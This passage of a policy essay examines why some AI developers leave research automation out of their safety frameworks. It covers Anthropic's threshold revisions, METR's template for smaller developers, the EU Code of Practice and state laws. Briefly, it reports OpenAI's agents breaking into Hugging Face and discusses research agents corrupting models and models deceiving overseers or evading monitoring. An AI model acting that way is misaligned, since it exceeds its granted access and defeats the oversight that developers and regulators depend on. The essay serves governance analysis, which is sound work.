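| Cybersecurity, from Epoch | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
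| Epoch's four months, doubled in case public benchmarks understate the gap | 8 | 4 |

If the leaders instead reached the new level in September or later, a developer four months behind would hold its next review before it caught up. A developer more than a year behind would always have at least one review before catching up.

Unlike the leaders, a follower can also use other companies' current models to forecast what its own will be able to do. If it is four months behind, its models in May will be able to do roughly what the leaders' models can do at its January review. The review should therefore assess what the company's models will be able to do before the next review, as well as what they can do now. This works only if the leaders publish enough for others to learn from. Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence suggest that they may not, and the leaders' best internal models can be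 ahead of anything they have released.

More frequent reviews help if the time between them is shorter than the developer's lag behind the leading laboratories. A developer four months behind that checks every three months gets at least one month's notice, though one month is very little time to build new safeguards. If it checks every six months, it could find out two months late.

Simkin and colleagues say that NVIDIA's teams reassess risk not only on a schedule but also when, for example, the technology matures or they significantly modify a component. Cohere apparently hasn't revised its framework since publishing it in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, and it scores 142.0 on Epoch's index. An open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 142.2 in May 2025. So a follower as strong as DeepSeek took three months to reach the level of a new Anthropic model, far less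 time than Cohere has gone without a revision.

### Automating research with someone else's model

The weakest premise is that the danger arises only in the most capable models. A weak model limits what outsiders can do with it, but the company's own researchers can rent or download a better one. A developer whose models are two years behind could still have agents from a leading laboratory write its code, run its experiments and generate its training data, while every model it built and tested remained far below the threshold.

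The use of bought-in models matters most for the danger that research agents corrupt the systems they build, which can arise no matter who built the agents. Bought-in models could also help a trailing developer catch up faster. If the developer uses the best model on the market, its research tools lag the leaders' only by the difference between the models the leaders sell and the ones they keep for themselves.

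There isn't much public evidence of how far other developers have automated their AI research. Simkin and colleagues mention using other AI models to add noise to test data, and one of NVIDIA's content filters is a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety model. Cohere says it generates synthetic data when building its models, but doesn't name the system that generates it. These are routine uses, far from agents doing research. Neither Cohere nor IBM gives a figure for how much of its own research AI does, so an outsider can't tell whether the share is 2% or 50%.

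It would be easy enough to do, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rise in revenue. Such models can also be cheap to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6, using a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). It estimated that the same attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable.

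Bought-in models also weaken Cohere's argument about its customers. Cohere bases its low ratings for misuse on workplace controls, which prevent things that employers don't want, but an AI company that automates its research does so on purpose. The argument may be right about most of Cohere's customers, since its list of typical customers includes no AI developers. But Cohere itself is certain to be doing AI research with access to its models.

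Cohere's framework has little to cover the use of AI agents by the company's own researchers. Its chief scientist decides whether a product is safe enough to offer to customers. The company also restricts access to unreleased weights, to protect them from thieves and disloyal staff. Neither measure would show whether Cohere's researchers were checking the agents' work properly. When a customer runs a model on its own machines, Cohere can't see the customer's data or computing environment, so it depends on the customer for monitoring.

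A leading laboratory that sells a model should deal with part of the risk, because it can test the model before selling it, monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. But it can't easily tell whether a customer's staff understand the code that the customer's agents write, and a threshold for the laboratory's own research doesn't cover the customer's research.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, no seller can intervene. AISI notes that people can then remove the model's safeguards, copy it and run it where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can never take it back. So a company that releases a model capable of AI research gives that ability to every other developer, including those with no safety framework. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model. IBM argues that openness makes people more likely to find and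 fix vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument about flaws in a model, but a model that is good at AI research may have no flaw to fix.

### Why smaller developers might do less

There is still a serious case for expecting less of companies behind the frontier. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that is clearly behind has promised nothing about its weaker models. Some laws make a similar distinction based on how much computing power a developer used for training. The UK government wrote in its guidance on emerging safety practices that many AI organisations operate "at a lower level of risk" and that it doesn't expect them to consider the full range of measures.

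The leaders may not have reached their own thresholds either. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the laboratory's thresholds for AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one before the end of 2027 at about 31%. If that is right, a company like Naver or G42 probably has even longer before its own models reach that level. But given the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, one laboratory's model card isn't enough to show that none of the leaders has reached its threshold.

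Smaller companies also have less computing power, which limits how much they gain from automation. Research agents can propose and code many more experiments, but a company with few chips can't run them all. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Having less computing power probably makes a runaway acceleration less likely at Moonshot than at OpenAI. But Moonshot isn't far behind, since Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release.

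Cost is a better argument against thorough testing than against any testing at all. Going by AISI's prices, running a model through even a long task can cost less than $100. Staff cost much more, because they have to build realistic tasks, give the model good tools, read through what it did and decide what the result means. A small team that does this for AI research may have less time to test for fraud or insecure code, which its customers are more likely to encounter.

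Finally, a weaker model may add almost no risk when anyone can already get a stronger one. If IBM stopped releasing its Granite models, someone who wanted to automate AI research could download Kimi K3. This is a good argument about releasing models, as long as many small contributions don't add up to a large one. But it doesn't apply to a company's own use of its models. If agents corrupt Cohere's next model, better models elsewhere won't fix it. The harm would probably be smaller than at a leading laboratory, because the corrupted model could do less.

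I think these arguments justify lighter duties for developers behind the frontier, but those developers should still have a way to notice when the lighter duties are no longer enough.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR has drafted a middle course, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which is a template policy for companies whose models are well behind the leaders'. It starts with tests that need few resources and adds more demanding ones only when a model passes a trigger. It lists AI research automation as a hazard from the start, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

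A developer following the template can treat its models as safe from catastrophic risk while three conditions hold:

- The models score below a set level on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They score well below human experts and earlier frontier models on a cheap test for each hazard. For AI research, this could be a coding benchmark such as LiveCodeBench, or RE-Bench.
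- The developer hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

When any condition fails, the full measures take effect immediately. The developer also forecasts how much computing power it would take to reach the triggers, and shares its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. For a developer four months behind the leaders, sharing them every three months would be much safer than every six.

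The full measures for AI research are demanding, and they apply when the company's own staff start using the model, not just when it is released. The company needs security strong enough to stop state hackers' top-priority operations. Before using the model internally, it must publish a plan for keeping its alignment methods (its ways of making models behave as intended) in step with growing capabilities. It also needs a safety case, a documented argument that the model won't cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotage of safety research.

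METR left the trigger scores blank and suggested the frontier of early 2024 as an example, which is now badly out of date. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch's index, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 141. If a company kept the 2024 level, any competitive new model might trigger the full measures. Raising the trigger every year to stay just behind the leaders would defeat its purpose, because the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on its rank.

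The template also calls for testing only the developer's own models, so it would miss a company that automated its research with another developer's models. Adding a trigger based on how much of the company's research is done by AI, whoever built it, could fix this. METR presents its templates as "illustrative only", not as recommendations, so a company could add the trigger without departing from any standard.

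### Why Magic listed it

Magic is a small company, and it probably listed AI research automation because of its business. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, says that Magic is building an AI software engineer and that its goal is "to automate AI research and code generation". Since Magic is trying to create this capability, it can hardly claim that the problem belongs only to other companies.

Some staff outside the three leading companies are also concerned about automating AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a July 2026 statement in which about 1,337 AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included senior people from Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Their support for the statement doesn't determine their employers' policies,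 as Meta's framework shows.

Magic's choice counts against the idea that small companies can ignore AI research automation, but it somewhat supports the idea that the kind of company matters. A firm that only adapts existing models to answer customers' questions has much less reason to list the risk than one that builds coding agents. Cohere and IBM fall somewhere in between. Both train language models, and Cohere gives code generation as an example of what its customers do.

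## The claim that it is too early

A developer can believe that AI research automation may well become dangerous and still want to learn more before writing a rule about it. This differs from calling the risk speculative, which means doubting that it will ever be real. No developer has said that it is too early for a rule on AI research automation, although G42's framework weakly implies it.

The argument that it is too early to cover AI research automation in a safety framework holds only if the science is young, a rule written now would do more damage than having no rule, and the developer will have time to write a better one before it is needed. The leading laboratories' experience shows that early rules often turn out wrong, but it gives much less support to the other two conditions.

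### G42's initial list

G42 published its framework in February 2025, following its pledge at the Seoul summit, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). The framework's "initial list" contained biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. In its online summary, G42 lists "Autonomous Operation and Advanced Manipulation" as "Potential future additions for high-impact use cases".

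Autonomous operation is the closest G42 comes to covering AI research automation, but the two are quite different. An agent that manages a warehouse for a week operates autonomously without doing any research. A model can also greatly speed up AI research while people direct the work, as happens at Anthropic. So G42 could add autonomous operation to its list and still have no rule about AI research.

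G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases, with capability definitions in the first six months, wider safeguards in the next six, and "continuous improvements" after a year. If the phases began at launch, the definitions were due by August 2025. In December 2025, METR still listed only the framework's original two risks. G42's summary gives no date for adding autonomous operation and no event that would prompt it, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 is still considering it.

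### Why write the rule early

The opposing view is that a developer should write its if-then commitments before the capability exists. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He accepted that the most powerful models of the time weren't yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. But he thought capabilities could change quickly and unpredictably, and he wanted developers to prepare for this without slowing down harmless work. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) proposed six possible future capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

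An early rule also gives a company's staff a deadline. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections before they want to train the model. A company that writes the rule after the capability arrives loses that incentive.

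Finally, a company that defines its threshold early can do so calmly. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its prospectus, filed between 26 October and 10 November. In the second, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research automation, and in the third it announced that it had met it. Anthropic was at least applying a definition it had published in July. If a company had been writing its first definition during those two weeks, its choice of words would have determined whether it had to make such an announcement, and it would have been making that choice in front of investors.

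Without a written rule, people may also get used to each new capability as it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, asks readers to imagine rules that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model seemed to deceive people. It claims that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and concludes that companies should pause now. This argument relies heavily on rules that nobody wrote, and Anthropic's first attempt at a threshold for autonomy shows how easily such a rule could have been wrong.

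### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

The strongest evidence for waiting is that the leading laboratories wrote thresholds early and then kept changing them. Anthropic records its changes in a log at the end of its policy. ASL-3 in the table is the third of Anthropic's levels of safeguards.

| Version | Change to the thresholds for autonomy and research | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model that can replicate and adapt on its own triggers stronger safeguards | To have some threshold while learning more about the threats |
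| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication now triggers only more testing and faster preparation; a new threshold covers AI research | Replication at the level first considered didn't need ASL-3; faster AI research could outpace risk evaluation |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
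| 3.0, February 2026 | The wording now refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite, mainly about what one company can promise alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Progress" means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Constant or slowing progress doesn't count, however much AI contributes | Discussion had exposed further problems |

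Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research automation four times in the 21 months after introducing it. It writes that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July change shows why. Suppose progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find, and AI doubled it. Progress would continue at its old pace, but half of it would depend on AI. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the decline in other sources of progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. That choice is reasonable, but someone drafting the rule in 2023 probably wouldn't have thought of the question.

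A developer that had waited would also have avoided two mistakes in Anthropic's early rules. Anthropic had promised to run a full set of evaluations every three months, but found that testing so often took time away from testing thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. It had also promised a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power, then concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to support such a precise figure.

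### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in late 2023 and a second version, with new criteria for choosing risks, in April 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described its work on machine learning research, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity as "preliminary analyses", but still built the framework around capability thresholds. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the framework had two thresholds for AI research.

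All three laboratories kept AI research automation on their lists through these changes, even as Anthropic demoted autonomous replication and OpenAI demoted long-range autonomy and dropped persuasion. The rewrites are good evidence that a first threshold will be badly worded, but they give other developers little reason to leave the risk out altogether.

### Were the early rules useful?

Many of the corrections came from using the rules. Anthropic discovered the problem with its testing schedule by trying to follow it, and readers found the ambiguity in version 3.0 because Anthropic had published it. In the first year under its rules, Anthropic also found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Without early rules, these lessons would have come later.

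The best argument for waiting is that a developer could let Anthropic find the flaws in its rule, then copy the corrected version. This would have been hard to answer in 2024. But the corrected text has been public since July 2026, so a developer can no longer justify having no rule by saying that nobody has tried one.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic's early rules with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with getting ASL-3 safeguards into use. In version 3.0 Anthropic abandoned its promise not to move ahead without adequate safeguards, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. thezvi, also a sharp critic of the policy, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made future cooperation harder. A company that had promised less in 2023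 would have run less risk of this.

According to thezvi, Karnofsky, who helped invent the if-then approach, now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. This is awkward for the if-then argument, but he has changed his mind only about how firmly a company should promise particular safeguards in advance. He backed a new policy that still sets a threshold for AI research automation, so he can't be counted as a supporter of waiting.

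*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Companies that have yet to make any could use it as an excuse not to start. Anthropic's retreat shows that a developer should be careful about what it promises to do at a threshold, but it could still make a modest promise, such as to publish its evidence and explain its decision when a model gets close.

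### Anthropic reaches its threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on expected as well as observed progress. Zinner writes a newsletter and shares the byline with a bot, so the filing is better evidence than his account of it. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, independently quotes the earlier warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

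The time it takes to develop a threshold is a serious problem for the claim that it is too early to include AI research automation in a safety framework. Anthropic took 21 months to get from its first research threshold to the July 2026 wording, and met the threshold four months later. If it had started a year later and learned at the same speed, it would have reached that wording in July 2027, eight months after needing it. A developer that copies the finished text can move faster, but it still has to set up its own tests and agree on what to do with the results.

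A developer that plans to write a rule when the danger gets closer has to notice when that happens. Anthropic told investors in November that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. No other developer is known to measure its own research as closely as Anthropic does, and a company that doesn't measure its use of AI in research is unlikely to notice an acceleration sooner.

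On the other hand, supporters of waiting can fairly say that going without a rule had not yet led to disaster by July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. However, METR calls this an early warning threshold, and an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

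Having a rule didn't give Anthropic a complete plan either. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy now requires it to obtain a full external review when it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on models that cross the threshold. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 20 days after the announcement, but the timing doesn't prove that the announcement led to the pause.

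### The cost of waiting a year

The growth in time horizons gives a rough idea of how much can change while a developer waits. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* days, then over a year:

Growth = 2^(365 / d)

Estimates of the doubling time vary a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 89 days for models since 2024 and roughly seven months (taken here as 207 days) for the trend since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at about four months. The last column of the table starts from 11.3 hours, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and assumes a 40-hour working week.

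| Doubling time | Growth in one year | What 11.3 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 38 hours, or about one working week |
| Four months | 8 times | 90 hours, or just over two weeks |
| 89 days | 17 times | 194 hours, or nearly five weeks |

Even on the slowest trend, if a developer waits a year to start preparing, its models will go from handling a day and a half of work to handling a week. If most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, as Clymer and colleagues estimate, the developer won't be ready for at least three years. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow 512-fold in that time.

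The 512 figure is unreliable because a trend that has lasted a few years may not last another three. The one-year figures are also uncertain. METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the true doubling time is probably somewhat longer. METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also differ roughly 24-fold, which is more than even the fastest trend would produce in a year.

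A longer time horizon also doesn't increase the danger by the same factor, since the model may still choose poor research questions. Assuming that everything will keep speeding up would be the opposite mistake. Cotra calculates that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings on Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

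The calculation still helps, because a year is a long time to wait whichever doubling time is right, and writing a rule too late is a much more serious mistake than writing it too early. A rule written too early takes some staff time and may need a few paragraphs revised, as Anthropic's did, whereas a developer that waits too long could find its models doing several times as much unsupervised work as when it last considered the question.

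### Watch lists

A developer that can't write a threshold yet could put AI research automation on a watch list, a published list of capabilities that it is studying but has not yet tied to safeguards. OpenAI's Research Categories are an example. By including long-range autonomy, OpenAI shows outsiders that it knows about the risk and gives them something to ask about, but it doesn't promise to hold back a model that has the capability.

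Anthropic's treatment of autonomous replication in version 2.0 was stronger. Anthropic called the capability a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic had to test the model's capabilities further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but didn't automatically have to apply them. This suits a capability whose dangers a company doesn't yet understand, because it links a definite event to a definite but fairly modest response. G42's "potential future additions" are weaker than either, since its summary doesn't commit the company to studying them.

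The main danger of a watch list is that a capability can stay on it indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes preparing for capabilities and risks "that have not yet emerged" as a challenge peculiar to AI frameworks. A company that only watches until a risk emerges hasn't met that challenge. It needs to specify in advance what would end the watching, which it can do without inventing its own measure. G42, for example, could promise to decide whether to add AI research automation within 90 days of any leading laboratory reporting that it has met its own threshold. Under that promise, Anthropic's announcement on 10 November would give G42 until 8 February 2027 to decide.

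## What regulation accepts as a reason for omission

Until 2025, a developer could leave AI research automation out of its safety framework for any reason or none. Laws in the European Union and three American states now limit that freedom for companies that train the largest models. The EU's rules make it hard for these companies to ignore AI research automation but don't require a separate threshold for it. The state laws don't name it. Both the EU and state laws exempt developers whose models took less computing power to train, so they openly accept one of the five reasons, that the problem belongs to the leading laboratories.

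### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Its third part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits these companies to writing a safety framework and giving the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.

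Measure 2.1 of the chapter requires a developer to search for risks itself and lets it reject any that it doesn't consider systemic. But the developer must always assess four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The Code lists AI research automation as a possible source of loss of control, though not as one of the four. It also includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among 14 model capabilities that a developer should consider as possible sources of risk in general.

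Measure 4.1 requires thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers may use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit, unless it is one of the four specified risks.

A company could therefore comply by using a tier based on, say, how well a model evades monitoring, without setting a threshold for AI research. It would still have to write scenarios in which people lose control of the model and analyse how each might happen. If none of the scenarios involved AI research automation, the company would have trouble defending the omission, because the Code explicitly mentions such automation and signatories are asked to interpret the list of risks in good faith.

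### How the Code treats the developers' arguments

The Code rejects most of the arguments for waiting. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and asks developers to extrapolate from current research trends. For every risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, so uncertainty about the future doesn't excuse a developer from giving one.

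The Code also treats amplifiers differently from Meta's 2025 framework. It lists features that can contribute to systemic risk, including that a risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". Speed and irreversibility are on the same list, but a risk doesn't need to have either, whereas Meta required at least one of them.

Some of the Code's smaller provisions apply more directly to AI research automation than its list of risks does. Before selling a model in the EU, a developer must send the AI Office a report that describes, among other things, the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". After releasing a model, the developer must also review its framework at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead. It must do so sooner if, for example, it expects that a change in how it develops models will make their risks unacceptable. Handing much of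 its research to AI agents could easily be such a change.

The Code's weak point is timing, because it calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life but requires the full assessment only before release and after certain later changes. A company that did not release its best research model could use it internally for months without sending the AI Office a report on it.

### Relief for weaker models

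The computing threshold already excludes many developers. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its capability. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 fall on opposite sides of the EU's compute threshold, although they are close in ability.

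Above the threshold, a developer has fewer duties for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from trivial differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. It can then skip outside evaluations for that risk and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

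Under this test, unlike Cohere's release rule, a gain in a dangerous ability counts against the model. But a developer can't easily use a rival's model as the reference, because the developer needs enough information to fully assess that model, including access to the weights.

Another exemption, which works less well, frees a developer from the Code's security rules for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But the security rules also cover sabotage by models, and include checking training data for signs of tampering. A developer behind the frontier can therefore skip protections against corrupted research agents, even though it may be using a much stronger model from another company to do its research.

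### Who signed, and what Meta must show

As of September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic aren't on the list.

A signature doesn't prove that the safety chapter applies to a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing that chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Cohere and IBM may be such providers. If either trains such a model, it will need measurable tiers for loss of control, which neither had published by December 2025.

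Microsoft signed the Code, but its published framework of February 2026 set no thresholds for loss of control. Microsoft may have set them in a version that only the AI Office can see, since the Code requires companies to publish no more than a summary. If it hasn't, its framework appears to fall short of Measure 4.1.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it complies. It isn't bound by Measure 4.1 and could propose a different way to assess the same risks.

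Meta must still address loss of control despite refusing to sign the Code. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the Commission's view that all providers of the most advanced models must address this risk. Meta's 2026 framework covers loss of control and treats autonomous AI research as a capability that could enable it. The Code has a similar structure, which Meta may or may not have adopted because of the law.

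### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so it isn't known whether they included any developers that omit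 AI research automation.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) also notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office briefed an advisory body on AI research automation that month. The Office is evidently following the subject, but that does not mean it has told any developer that its framework has a gap.

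The Office may also be too small to check many frameworks closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafting chairs had wanted 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

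Developers could still be fined for an omission years later. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Does California's law cover AI research automation?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but only for "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

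- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

AI research automation isn't on this list, and faster research alone would never meet the definition. The leading laboratories regard losing track of what a company's models can do as a serious danger, but this could happen without any incident that qualifies under the law.

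But AI research automation can still matter as a cause. Suppose a developer uses one frontier model to build another, and the second carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. California's law covers risks from a developer's *use* of a frontier model, and the incident need only involve "a frontier model". These could naturally be read as two different models. A court might decide that they have to be the same one, but the text doesn't require it. If they can be different, California's definition reaches further than Meta's 2025 framework, which covered only catastrophes that resulted directly from a model.

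The definition of "catastrophic risk" was partly a compromise. As lawmakers narrowed the bill, they folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AI research automation would have fitted more obviously into a law organised around capabilities.

### Internal use

SB 53 is stronger on developers' use of models before release. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

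These provisions apply to AI research agents even though the law never mentions such agents. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. However, the duties cover only the developer's own frontier models, so they might not apply to research done with a rented model.

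A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. OpenAI would presumably have to explain dropping AI self-improvement from its framework, but a company that had never listed the risk would not have to explain the omission.

A developer that gives a reason for the omission takes on a small legal risk, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company not to give a reason.

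Developers that omit the risk could face some pressure from a provision requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum already sees an emerging consensus on covering AI research automation, so a developer that leaves it out may eventually have to explain why it disagrees. But a developer can describe its approach to best practices without adopting all of them, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would matter little to Meta or NVIDIA.

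### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that align the RAISE Act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. The regulator could perhaps use that power to ask for more detail about AI research automation, but it may not.

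Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same three kinds of incident and the same provisions on internal use as California's law.

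Illinois's version mainly adds a yearly independent audit, required from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls. The audit could reveal that a company ignores its own rules on research agents. But an auditor would have little basis for criticising a company that had no such rules, because the law doesn't require a category for AI research automation.

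All three laws set a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, higher than the EU's, and require a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch speculatively estimates that even GPT-5 falls below the threshold, though one model above it is enough to make its developer subject to the law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

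NVIDIA's narrow definition of a frontier model therefore does not exempt it from the laws. They will apply if NVIDIA trains a model with enough computing power, even one less capable than its rivals' models.

### The five reasons under each law

The table applies to developers that follow the EU Code. A company that doesn't sign the Code has more freedom over its methods, but still has to address loss of control.

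| Reason for omission | EU Code of Practice | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
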